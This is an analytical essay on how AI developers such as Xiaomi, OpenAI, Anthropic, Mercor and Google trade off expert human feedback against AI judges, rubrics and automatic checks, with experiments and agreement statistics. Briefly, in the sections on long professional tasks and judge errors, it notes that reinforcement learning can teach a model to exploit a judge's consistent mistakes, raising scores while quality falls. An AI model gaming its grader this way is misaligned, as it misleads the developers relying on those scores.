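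Foody objects to this approach, saying that a model gets too many of the criteria wrong. Xiaomi tried to remove the bad ones by looking for criteria on which different AI judges disagreed or the same judge gave inconsistent verdicts, because these were likely to be ambiguous. A reviewing agent also read attempts by stronger and weaker models, then loosened criteria that rejected good work and tightened those that accepted incomplete work. Finally, Xiaomi created fake solutions that looked right without completing the task, to test whether the rubric would reject them.

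Xiaomi's description of this process mentions no lawyer, banker or accountant. The company added the review of attempts because, as it acknowledges, consistent verdicts don't prove that a rubric measures success. But the reviewer is also an AI model. If a contract needs a particular clause and none of the models identifies that need, the rubric can still omit the clause.

MiMo-V2.6 improved on a separate test of office workflows during training, so the AI-written tasks may well have helped. But Xiaomi trained the model on all its fields together, so some of the improvement could have come from training on coding. The case shows that a developer can train for professional work with rubrics that no professional wrote, but not whether an accountant's rubrics would have produced a better model.

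### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

Closed developers publish less about their data, and they describe their safety and character training in the most detail. OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in December 2024 for its o-series reasoning models. The method starts with human-written safety rules, such as which requests to refuse and how.

1. OpenAI gives a model a prompt together with the relevant rules, and the model reasons about the rules before it answers.
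2. An AI judge that can also see the rules selects the best examples.
3. OpenAI removes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the reasoning and answers, so that the model learns to recall the rules for itself.
4. In reinforcement learning, the model answers more prompts and an AI judge with access to the rules scores the answers.

Deliberative alignment doesn't require people to write or label answers. The model learns the content of the rules and reasons about them when a user makes a request, whereas in Constitutional AI it received a principle only while revising or judging answers. People still decide what the rules are, and the AI judge can't fix a badly conceived rule.

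Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. It is far longer than the 16 principles of 2022, and much of it explains reasons. Anthropic says that Claude uses the document to generate training data, including rankings of possible answers and conversations in which its values matter. Anthropic's staff wrote the constitution and asked outside experts for comments, so expert judgment entered the training through the text.

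Using either method does not mean that the companies have stopped using human labelers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) lists data from labeling services and paid contractors among its training sources, alongside synthetic data. Anthropic's system cards have also mentioned workers who choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behavior, so the company has continued to pay people to make some comparisons. OpenAI's cards for its GPT-5 models refer to data from users, human trainers and researchers. The cards do not specify how many of these people are experts or which subjects they cover.

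### Does the source of feedback follow the skill?

A simple rule would be that AI judges handle safety and tone, automatic checks handle mathematics and code, and experts write the standards for professional work. The table lists the scoring of answers separately from the human work behind that scoring.

| Model | Published | Skill | What scores the answers | Human work that the developer describes |
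|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Helpfulness and safety | Reward models | More than a million comparisons |
| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | General conversation | GPT-4o's ratings | Some of the prompts |
| OpenAI o-series | December 2024 | Safety | AI judge with written rules | The rules |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Mathematics and code | Automatic checks | Editing of early worked examples |
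| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Mathematics and science | Automatic checks | Some questions and answers |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Writing and open questions | The model itself, with rubrics | Some of the rubrics |
| Claude | January 2026 | Values and character | Claude's rankings, with other feedback not itemized | The constitution |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | Mathematics and science | Judge models or other evaluation systems | Problems developed with vendors |
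| GLM-5 | February 2026 | Tone and general conversation | Rules, reward models and AI judges | Expert answers as examples of style |
| DeepSeek-V4 | April 2026 | Tasks that are hard to verify | The model itself, with rubrics | A "minimal" set of annotations |
| MiMo-V2.6 | October 2026 | Code | Software tests and an AI judge | Employees' requests and vendors' data |
| MiMo-V2.6 | October 2026 | Office work | Software checks and an AI judge | Real-world files and a survey of tasks |
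| MiMo-V2.6 | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | Automatic checks | Software flaws that people had confirmed |

The rule works fairly well for scoring answers. Programs score what they can, and AI judges score most of the rest. MiMo's coding tasks are a partial exception, because they use an AI judge as well as tests.

The rule works much less well for the human contribution. Zhipu bought mathematics problems and used expert writing to improve tone, although neither job would go to experts under the rule. Xiaomi had AI agents write rubrics for office work, a job that would go only to experts under the rule.

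Some developers also follow the rule for professional work. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), a study of expert rubrics, reports training GLM 4.6 on simulated customer support with rubric-based rewards. The model gained 11.4 percentage points on unseen tasks of the same kind and 6.8 points on a test of quite different office tools. In medicine, AI judges rely on human work even when no doctor marks the answers. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that medical records, conversations and rubric standards determine which answers such a judge learns to reward.

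I think the availability of existing human work explains the exceptions better than the skill does. Xiaomi's cybersecurity training, for example, needed a great deal of human work, but that work already existed. The model has to write an input that triggers a known flaw in a program, and Xiaomi could draw on tens of thousands of human-confirmed cases from OSS-Fuzz, a public project for finding software flaws. A simple program can then check whether the software crashed in the right place and in the right way. Xiaomi rejected AI judges for this job because they gave different verdicts on the same answer.

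A developer has more reason to pay for new training material when the public supply runs out. In mathematics, that happens once a model has mastered the public problems, but in law it may happen much earlier because the useful corrections were never made public. This would explain why vendors sell both very hard mathematics problems and quite ordinary office tasks.

Experts also contribute to the tests of finished models. DeepSeek measured V4's competitive programming skill with test suites that domain experts built. One of the tests Xiaomi used covers workplace tasks that domain experts named as priorities for AI agents. Both developers could use less human work in training and still depend on people to evaluate the results.

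### Missing budgets and borrowed labor

None of these accounts gives a budget for human data. Xiaomi reports what it spent on compute for reinforcement learning, but not what it paid its vendors. Zhipu doesn't say how many problems vendors helped to write or what they cost. A mention of "annotation vendors" could refer to a few hundred problems or to most of the collection. The table can therefore show that a developer used human work, but not how much it used compared with the others.

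Omissions are also hard to interpret, because companies have little reason to advertise their suppliers and technical reports concentrate on new methods. A report might describe a new grading algorithm over several pages and mention the purchase of 5,000 rubrics only briefly or not at all.

Open models may also benefit from experts whom another company paid. Tülu 3 is a clear case. The Tülu team needed fewer human comparisons partly because GPT-4o supplied ratings, and OpenAI had already collected human feedback for years to train its own models. GLM-5's developers made more limited use of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which helped them decide which problems were solvable. That is useful, but it provides much less information than a worked answer or a grade.

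Models can also learn from other models' outputs through the public web, which now contains a lot of text from closed models. DeepSeek filters out batches of automatically generated pages, and Zhipu tries to exclude AI-generated documents from its mathematics and science data, but such filters can't catch everything. DeepSeek's documentation lists "N/A" under model dependencies, which doesn't establish whether V4 learned from other models' outputs.

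Because of this borrowing, the open models may not show how much frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind rely on experts. Developers that are catching up can use a stronger model to rate answers or to find problems at the right level of difficulty. The developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to use, so it may need experts for work that the others can leave to AI.

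## Controlled experiments: training on human feedback, AI feedback and mixtures

A technical report can show which feedback a developer used, but not how the model would have turned out with another kind. To find out, researchers train the same model more than once and change only who supplies the feedback. These experiments can help show whether developers need experts to grade answers or mainly to set the standard for grading them.

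### AI and human labels for summaries and dialogue

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google ran the best-known direct comparison of human and AI feedback in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), where RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model on three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful replies and giving harmless replies. For each task they took existing preference comparisons labeled by people, 92,000 for summaries and more than 40,000 for each kind of reply. They trained one reward model on the human choices and another on the choices that PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger model, made between the same answers. They then used reinforcement learning against each reward model to produce two finished models for each task.

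To evaluate the results, people rated outputs for about 2,000 prompts across the experiments, with three raters for each. The baseline is the model before reinforcement learning.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Raters prefer the AI-feedback model to the baseline | 71% | 63% |
| Raters prefer the human-feedback model to the baseline | 73% | 64% |
| Raters prefer the AI-feedback model to the human-feedback model | 50% | 52% |

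None of the differences between AI and human feedback in the table is statistically significant. For harmlessness, raters judged each reply separately and found 88 percent of the AI-feedback model's replies harmless, compared with 76 percent for human feedback and 64 percent for the baseline. That advantage for AI feedback is statistically significant.

The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the two kinds of feedback work equally well. If the 50 percent result came from 500 comparisons, the true figure could easily be four points higher or lower. Both trained models also scored better partly because their summaries were longer, averaging more than 160 characters against the baseline's 132. After a statistical correction for length, the AI-feedback model's win rate falls from 71 to 59 percent against the baseline and from 50 to 47 percent against the human-feedback model.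 The researchers also used a language model's judgments to help choose which saved version of each model to test, so AI preferences had some influence on both models.

The experiment also suggests that an AI judge's agreement with people is a poor predictor of how well it will train a model. When the small PaLM 2 model supplied the labels instead of the large one, agreement with human choices on summaries dropped from 78.0 to 62.7 percent. Yet raters still preferred the resulting model to the baseline 68 percent of the time, not significantly less than the 71 percent with the large model's labels. In another test, a better prompt raised the large model's agreement only from 76.1 to 78.0 percent, but raters preferred the resulting model's summaries to those of the model trained with the original prompt 59 percent of the time.

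Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67. The AI figure assumes GPT-4's prices at the time and two readings of each pair, with the order swapped to cancel out models' tendency to favor whichever answer comes first (or last). The human figure is based on what Google Cloud charged to have people read about 300 words. AI prices have since dropped, and *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) puts the cost of a judgment at $0.01 or less. Experts cost far more than Google Cloud's annotators. At the $111 an hour that Mercor says it pays, two minutes of an expert's time costs $3.70, at least 370 times as much as the AI judgment.

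But choosing between two summaries of a Reddit post requires no professional qualification, so the result is weak evidence about whether a developer can do without feedback from doctors. The researchers write that carefully trained human experts should remain the gold standard in medicine, law and employment.

### Whether a stronger model explains the gain

PaLM 2 Large was more capable than the small model it was helping to train, so some of the benefit of AI feedback might have come from access to a better model, which could have helped in other ways. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) tested this possibility. At the time, open-source developers often trained a model to imitate answers by GPT-3.5 and then used the stronger GPT-4 to compare answers. The researchers tried having GPT-4 write the answers to imitate as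 well.

They did this with several open models, including Llama, Mistral and Yi, using real users' prompts to ChatGPT. Where they used AI feedback, a model first imitated answers to 10 percent of the prompts and then learned from GPT-4's comparisons of answers to the other 90 percent.

| Who wrote the answers to imitate | Who compared answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Nobody | Starting point |
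| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Often more than 10 points better |
| GPT-4 | Nobody | As good as GPT-3.5's answers with GPT-4's comparisons, or better |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Little or no further gain |

The pattern was the same when Anthropic's Claude replaced GPT-4. The score is the share of 805 instructions on which an AI judge preferred the trained model's answer to an older GPT-3 model's. Its standard error is about 1.8 points, so small gaps between models could be due to chance. The judge had also supplied the feedback, which should have favored AI feedback over imitation, so the finding that AI feedback did not win is more convincing.

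Sharma and colleagues explain the result with a simulation of 100 possible answers. A strong teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile for quality and a weak student's around the 40th. Training with a judge that ranks the student's answers perfectly improves the student, but the student remains worse than the teacher because it produces few really good answers to reward, so copying the teacher works better.

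This experiment had no group trained on human feedback, and the researchers warn against applying its conclusion to feedback from people. People find it easier to pick the better of two essays than to write a good one, so their comparisons may reflect better judgment than their written answers. The experiment also does not show how much AI feedback helps the developer of the strongest model, or whether an expert could replace the teacher.

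### Sending some comparisons to people

Developers can also combine the two sources. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model for summaries on human and AI labels together. The summarization model trained with it beat the baseline 71 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for human labels alone, but the difference was not significant. At least for this task, adding AI labels to a large set of human ones did not improve the results.

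In *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), Miranda and colleagues started with comparisons that had both a human and an AI label, and built a system to choose between the two.

1. From the same comparisons, they make many training sets, each using human labels for a different selection of prompts and AI labels for the rest.
2. They train a reward model on each set and test it.
3. A prediction model learns from these tests how the result depends on the kinds of prompt that had human labels.
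4. Given new prompts, the system tries out many ways of dividing them between people and AI, predicts the result of each, and uses the best.

The mixtures chosen this way trained better reward models than either source alone. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised a moderate safety concern, perhaps because AI labels are good enough on easy prompts and human labelers also struggle with the hardest ones. However, a better reward model doesn't always train a better language model. In Google's experiment, reward models trained on human labels predicted human choices better than those trained on AI labels on all three tasks (79.3 percent against 74.2 for summaries), but the language models trained with them were no better.

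A simpler kind of routing relies on the AI judge's own predictions. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) derives such a rule for ranking models, though not for training them. An AI judge estimates how people would vote on each pair of answers. The rule then sends pairs to a person at random, with probabilities based on these estimates. It sets the probabilities to make the final ranking as precise as the budget allows, and lowers them for expensive comparisons. Every pair has some minimum chance of going to a person, even when the AI judge is confident.

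The savings could be large. Having experts label 10,000 comparisons at $3.70 each would cost $37,000, while having an AI judge read all of them at a cent each and experts label a tenth would cost $3,800. But the minimum chance matters a lot in expert fields. In the bicarbonate example, a judge might confidently prefer the answer that gives all 780 mEq at once, and a system that asked a doctor only about cases where the judge was unsure would miss the mistake.

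People can also contribute by guiding AI labelers instead of labeling a fixed share of the data. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), AI labelers receive nearly the same guidelines as the human annotators, along with up to eight comparisons that are already labeled, so one human judgment can influence many AI ones. A developer must also decide whether to buy comparisons at all. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) derive a way to split a fixed budget between correct answers and preferences, much like choosing between paying a doctor to write an answer and paying her to compare two. Their result is mainly mathematical and doesn't give a ratio that a developer could use for medicine or law.

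### Rubrics written by physicians and by models

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI ran the closest test of expert standards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 3,500 medical conversations from HealthBench, for which physicians had already written rubrics. GPT-4o mini graded the model's answers during training. The researchers varied the information GPT-4o mini was given for grading, and also tried training the model simply to imitate expert answers. They scored each resulting model on 1,000 other HealthBench conversations, using the physicians' rubrics.

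| How the model was trained | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| AI judge with no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| AI judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI judge with a model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| AI judge with a human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| AI judge with a model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The form of the expert's contribution mattered most. Imitating expert answers gave the worst result. The score was 11 points higher when a judge compared the model's attempts with a reference answer, and another 4 points higher when another model first turned the reference into a rubric. The failure of imitation is surprising because copying GPT-4 had worked. It fits the idea that people are better at judging answers than at writing exemplary ones, but a few thousand examples may also be too few to teach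 a small model by imitation.

Rubrics written by physicians did no better than rubrics a model wrote from reference answers. If that result holds up, a developer could pay a doctor to answer a question and have a model write the rubric. The doctor would still be needed, because removing the reference answers lowered the score by 3.9 points.

Even that gap may depend on which model writes the rubric. The 32.0 percent came from rubrics written by OpenAI's o3-mini. When GPT-4o wrote rubrics without reference answers, the trained model scored 34.2, only 0.6 points below the result for human-written rubrics. These differences are small compared with the likely noise. The paper gives no error bars for them, and elsewhere it reports 37.2 percent for what looks like nearly the same setup as the one that scored 35.9. A one-point gap between physicians and a model therefore shouldn't be taken as evidence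 that either is better. The gap of nearly 11 points between a judge given a physician's rubric and a judge given nothing is much harder to dismiss.

Newer models write better rubrics, and some of the methods come from companies that sell expert work. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Handshake AI. A model drafts several rubrics for a task and keeps the one that best separates good answers from bad. It then adds criteria for flaws it finds in sample answers and removes criteria that are shallow or irrelevant. Qwen3.5-9B did 4.5 percent better on HealthBench when trained on these rubrics than when trained on rubrics from the strongest rival method. Scores from the rubrics also followed scores from expert rubrics 9 percent more closely than those from the best alternative. But the training comparison included only model-written rubrics, so it can't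 show whether the remaining difference from expert rubrics matters.

*RubricRAG* (2026) reports that model-written rubrics capture the general intent of human ones but miss their finer structure and clinically grounded criteria. Showing the model human rubrics for similar questions helps. A model-written rubric could still train a model well if the missing criteria seldom affect which answer scores higher, but it would do so badly if a missing criterion concerned the one mistake that could harm a patient.

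*APTER* (2026) gives the clearest recent result in favor of experts. It compared two ways of setting the criteria for each question, drawing them from a framework that experts had defined for the whole field or writing a separate rubric for each question. The judge, scoring formula and training settings stayed the same. Scores were higher with the expert framework, at 50.54 against 47.27 on HealthBench and 41.63 against 32.98 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the larger gain amounts to between two and three problems. The comparison also changes both the experts' involvement and the use of a shared framework, so a shared framework written by a model might have produced some of the same gain.

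The method of writing rubrics can matter a lot even when no expert takes part. *Writer-R1* (2026) compares two ways of getting rubrics from models for training Qwen3-4B to write. Rubrics that a model generated directly led to a score of 0.766 on a writing test, and rubrics from an inductive method led to 0.863. In finance and business writing, the scores were 0.74 and 0.88. An experiment that compares expert rubrics with those from a careless prompt could therefore find a large advantage for experts that a better prompt would remove.

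Experiments that replace whole datasets are even harder to interpret. *Optimsyn* (2026) reports that model-made training examples beat existing open datasets, including human-annotated ones, in medicine and the humanities. The datasets contain different questions as well as different answers, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of human annotation. It does show that datasets made by people aren't always better.

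### Training on small sets of expert tasks

Vendors often claim that a small amount of expert data can improve a model substantially. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a test of that claim in which researchers trained Qwen3-4B on four-fifths of a set of 402 prompts, with an average of 7.44 expert-checked criteria per prompt. The AI judge cost about $12 for the entire run. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell. The researchers report the best of ten saved versions and caution that their significance figure doesn't account for this selection. They did not train a comparison model on criteria written by another model.

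Mercor's experiments are much closer to the work that experts now do. They use APEX-Agents, Mercor's test of 480 office tasks that investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers created (Vidgen, Fennelly and colleagues, *APEX-Agents*, 2026). Mercor supplied separate expert-made tasks for training. Applied Compute, a company that trains models for businesses, did the training in the first two experiments. For the latest experiment, Mercor worked with the makers of SkyRL, an open training system.

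| Published | Model | Training tasks | Tasks passed on the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | GLM-4.6 | 874 | 3.8% before, nearly double after |
| February 2026 | GLM-4.7 | Almost 2,000 | Corporate law: 26.6% after |
| September 2026 | Qwen3.5-397B | 1,928 | 16.1% before, 27.3% after |

In January, *Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) concluded that more data would probably bring further gains, because scores had risen almost linearly during training. The February experiment doubled the number of tasks but also switched to a newer model, so it can't show how much the extra tasks added.

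Another complication with the February result is that the original and trained models ran in different harnesses, as Foody, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) disclose in a footnote to *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents*. (A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and passes messages between them.) They say the original model's harness often improves performance, so the comparison may understate the gain. Still, harnesses can make a big difference. In September, Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) reported that repairs to the harness raised a smaller Qwen model's average score from 22.74 to 28.69 percent without any training. That was about as much as a full pass through the expert tasks would have added without the repairs.

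The September experiment is the best documented of the three. Mercor published the training code, the model weights and records of the tests, and found that the gains largely carried over to a different harness. It warns that the score from a single run of the 480 tasks can vary by one to three points. The 11-point improvement is well outside that range, so it is fairly safe to conclude that training on these tasks works.

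But Mercor sells the tasks, and none of its three accounts reports a control model trained on AI-written tasks. The experiments compare training on expert tasks with no extra training. A buyer would want to know how expert tasks compare with AI-written office tasks like those Xiaomi used for MiMo-V2.6.

The changes in the model's behavior suggest that such tasks might teach many of the same skills. The original GLM-4.7 often repeated broken commands or failed to open the right files. After training, it averaged 43 steps per task instead of 72 and ran code in 98 percent of attempts instead of 19 percent. A model needs these skills to do a lawyer's work on a computer, but someone without a law degree could design tasks that teach them.

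Training mostly made the model more diligent, even in one of Mercor's examples that looks more like legal skill. The task, from the January experiment, was to check whether a company's payouts to shareholders complied with American tax law. The original model assumed that the payments matched the ownership stakes and wrongly approved them in a polished memo. The trained model read the relevant sections of the tax code, recalculated the payments and found that the company had overpaid one shareholder. The tax code was among the files supplied, so the model did not need to know it already. An expert may still have been needed to plant a problem that a careless reader would miss.

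Robinson (2026), in *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set*, found a similar effect outside the trained professions. The February model improved from 52.5 to 58.2 percent on APEX, where the model receives the exact files it needs and uses no tools. Medicine improved most, although the training tasks covered only law, consulting and finance. In one medical task, the original model recommended the right kinds of test but left out details that the trained model included, such as taking biopsies during a colonoscopy. Robinson attributes the gain to better working habits. Such habits are useful to a developer that wants broad improvement, but this explanation weakens the case that the value of the training came from the experts' knowledge of their own fields.

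The trained models were also far from the frontier. On a later Mercor leaderboard, Google's Gemini 4 Argon passes 82.4 percent of APEX-Agents tasks, though probably on a revised version of the test. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) says that the revision stopped rewarding noncommittal answers, so some earlier scores may have been too generous. Training tasks that teach a weaker model to open files may do little to improve a model that already scores this high.

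Applied Compute has since started from a stronger model, GLM-5.1, which it trained on legal work with Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers. Applied Compute's *Training a State-of-the-Art Legal Agent with Harvey* (2026) reports that the share of rubric criteria the model met on Harvey's own test rose from 85.3 to 91.3 percent. Yet Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute* reports that the model met every criterion on only 12.6 percent of tasks. A model can miss few criteria overall and still miss at least one on most tasks. If a task had 23 independent criteria and the model met each with a probability of 0.913, it would meet all of them about 12 percent of the time (0.913²³). A law firm would still need a lawyer to check the documents, because most would have something missing to find and repair.

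### The missing comparison for long professional tasks

These experiments provide good evidence that AI labels can replace human ones for ordinary summaries and conversations. For short medical answers, they suggest that expert input helps an AI judge, but they don't establish whether the expert has to write the rubric. The evidence is weakest for long professional tasks, because researchers usually train on short prompts and use an AI judge to score the results. *RubricArmor* (2026), which is typical of recent work, trains three models on rubrics for 2,000 ordinary chat requests and uses GPT-4.1 to score them. If the AI judges in training and testing miss the same flaw, a model can get worse in that respect while its score rises.

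A fair test of expert-written tasks would train two copies of one model in the same harness with the same amount of compute. One copy would learn from tasks and rubrics written by lawyers, and the other from those written by the best available model. Practicing lawyers would then grade both copies' work on new cases without knowing which copy had produced it. A third copy, trained on AI-written tasks that lawyers had corrected, would show whether experts could do less of the writing.

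Large developers can afford to run this comparison. At $2,000 each, Foody's example price for legal tasks, 2,000 expert tasks would cost a customer about $4 million, which is a strong reason to test whether AI-written tasks work equally well. Some developers have probably already done so without publishing the results. If so, their continued purchases of expert tasks are modest evidence that those tasks worked better, at least for the models they were training at the time.

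## Measurement studies: how often AI judges agree with experts

Researchers test an AI judge by having it grade answers that experts have also graded, then counting how often the grades match. This costs far less than training two models, and it separates the judge's mistakes from other factors that affect training. It can also help show whether a judge given an expert's rubric grades as well as the expert, which the training experiments did not settle.

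An AI judge's rate of agreement with experts means little without knowing how often experts agree with one another. Suppose a judge agrees with a doctor on 75 percent of answers. If two doctors agree with each other on 95 percent, the judge is making many mistakes that a doctor wouldn't. If they also agree on only 75 percent, replacing one of them with the judge would change little. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical test, two physicians and an AI grader each mark 50 randomly chosen cases, and the researchers measure how well the physicians agree before they assess the grader.

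### Agreement beyond chance

Graders who pass most answers will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a doctor and an AI judge each pass 75 of 100 answers and give the same verdict on 80. If they had assigned their verdicts at random, both would pass an answer 56.25 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75) and both would fail it 6.25 percent of the time (0.25 × 0.25). Chance agreement is therefore 62.5 percent, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or about 0.47. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. A judge that passed every answer would match this doctor 75 percent of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

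Many studies instead report macro-F1, which *ClinConsensus* (2026) explains. For each verdict, F1 is twice the number of answers that received it from both graders, divided by the total number of times the two graders gave it. In the example, both pass 65 answers and both fail 15, so F1 is 130/150 = 0.87 for passes and 30/50 = 0.60 for fails. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.73. The rarer verdict counts as much as the common one, so a judge can't score well by recognizing only good answers.

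The same 100 answers give an agreement rate of 80 percent, a kappa of 0.47 and a macro-F1 of 0.73. Macro-F1 equals (1 + kappa) / 2 when both graders pass the same share of answers and is lower when the shares differ, which helps in comparing studies that use different measures.

### With an expert's rubric

OpenAI's HealthBench set the pattern for testing judges with rubrics. Its rubrics for clinical conversations contain 48,562 criteria. To check the AI grader, OpenAI calculated its macro-F1 against physicians' verdicts on whether an answer met a criterion, treating those verdicts as correct.

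In *PRBench* (2025), Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues at the data vendor Scale AI applied the method to law and finance. They recruited 182 professionals, who wrote 1,100 questions and 19,356 criteria for marking the answers. For 101 of the questions, two experts and three AI models marked answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 against those criteria.

| Grader | Kappa with the experts | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
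| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

The two best judges are slightly ahead of the other expert on kappa and slightly behind on macro-F1. The expert's two figures are slightly inconsistent, because a kappa of 0.589 allows a macro-F1 of at most 0.795 on the same verdicts. If the macro-F1 is right, the expert's kappa must be at least 0.626. Either way, the difference is tiny. Given a rubric, a 2025 model could mark these legal and financial answers about as consistently as a second professional.

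Akyürek and colleagues note that both AI judges and experts had higher macro-F1 scores in their study than in HealthBench. The physicians marking HealthBench answers therefore agreed with each other less than the lawyers and finance professionals did, so an AI judge of medical answers can match the experts with a lower score.

*ProfBench*, by Wang, Jung and colleagues at Nvidia (2025), sets a much higher standard. The team had 38 experts write 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, each asking for the kind of multi-page report that a professional might request from a junior colleague. The experts then marked three models' reports against their own rubrics. When two more experts in the same field regraded 1,127 of these verdicts, agreement was almost perfect, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of the measure for more than two graders) of 0.912.

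Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of more than 40 AI judges, had a macro-F1 of 0.792 against the experts, which corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.58. The best judges on PRBench had almost the same kappa, 0.60. But the experts agreed with each other much more in this study, with a kappa of 0.91, than on PRBench, where it was about 0.6. A judge's mistakes are easy to see when experts read a rubric the same way, but a judge can make just as many mistakes and still appear to match experts who disagree as often as those on PRBench did.

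Gemini's macro-F1 also varied by field:

- Physics: 0.873
- Consulting: 0.826
- Finance: 0.719
- Chemistry: 0.702

This result counts against the idea that judges fail mainly where professional knowledge is unwritten, because chemistry has a vast public literature while consultants keep most of their reports private. But the experts' rubrics may already have contained the private knowledge the judges needed. Each field's figure also comes from only about ten tasks, and the judges saw the criterion and the report but not the original request.

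Judges with similar overall scores can make opposite mistakes. GPT-4.1 marked about 5 percentage points more criteria as met than the experts did, while Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning marked 8 to 11 points fewer. Training with GPT-4.1 as the judge would reward some work that falls short of the rubric, while training with Claude would fail to reward some work that meets it.

Even if a judge often misreads single criteria, many of these errors cancel out in an average score. Wang and colleagues eventually chose an open OpenAI model as their judge, which cost $0.70 for a full run of the judging test. It estimated each of the three models' overall scores to within 0.7 to 1.3 points of the experts' figures. In training, random errors mostly add noise, but reinforcement learning can train a model to exploit a mistake that the judge makes every time.

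*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested AI judges on even longer work, in which an AI agent has to reproduce a machine-learning paper's results by writing and running its own code. The OpenAI researchers spent several weeks on the rubric for each of 20 papers, working with one of that paper's authors, and the rubrics contain 8,316 criteria in total. People then graded attempts at five papers by hand to provide an answer key for testing the judges.

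| Judge | F1 | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.49 | $0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |

An expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt. Twenty hours would cost $2,220 at the average rate of $111 an hour that Mercor says it pays, compared with $66 for o3-mini. Starace and colleagues call o3-mini a reasonable stand-in for a human judge, though less accurate than an expert.

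### With a reference answer, and without one

A reference answer gives the judge less guidance than a rubric, because the judge has to work out which differences from the reference matter. It can still greatly increase the judge's agreement with experts, as *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) showed with questions in mathematics, reasoning, business and finance.

MT-Bench, a popular test, came with reference answers by GPT-4. Researchers checked 40 of them and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). GPT-4 got the sign of one term wrong and concluded that the area was 0 and there was no triangle, when the area is actually 3. An AI judge that relied on this reference would mark every correct answer wrong.

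The researchers corrected these references and had finance experts write 160 new questions with answers, which took about an hour per question. Three analysts with finance degrees marked each of 1,200 model answers as correct or incorrect. The researchers dropped the 13 percent of cases without a clear majority, then asked AI models to grade the rest under three conditions. The table gives scores for how well the AI judges agreed with the analysts.

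| Judge | Questions | No reference | Judge's own reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | All | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | Those it answered wrongly | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | All | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Those it answered wrongly | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |

GPT-4o was a poor judge of answers to questions it couldn't answer itself, and writing its own reference first barely helped. A human-written reference raised its agreement on these questions to about its level on the whole set. Margins of error on these questions are wide, about 0.12 either way for GPT-4o, but the improvement is several times larger. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with the analysts more when given human-written references than GPT-4o did when given model-written ones.

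This matters a lot for training because the most useful tasks are those a model often fails. A model that grades its own answers, as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 sometimes do, is likely to judge worst on those same tasks. The problem is hard to see in an overall agreement rate, which includes all the easy questions. A developer could avoid the problem by paying an expert to write the correct answer once, so that even a weak judge can grade against it.

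Even with a correct reference answer, an AI judge doesn't always agree with human raters. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) describes a test on statute law in which the judge had the official answer to each question. It gave the same verdict as human raters on 88.3 percent of GPT-4o's answers, which works out to a kappa of about 0.74. The two raters, researchers rather than lawyers, had the same official answers and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.88.

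Nearly all of the judge's mistakes came from being too strict. It rejected about 15 percent of the answers that people accepted, often because they were accurate but lacked some detail, and it accepted only about 3 percent of the answers that people rejected. A model trained with this judge would probably learn to write longer answers, because adding detail would make rejection less likely.

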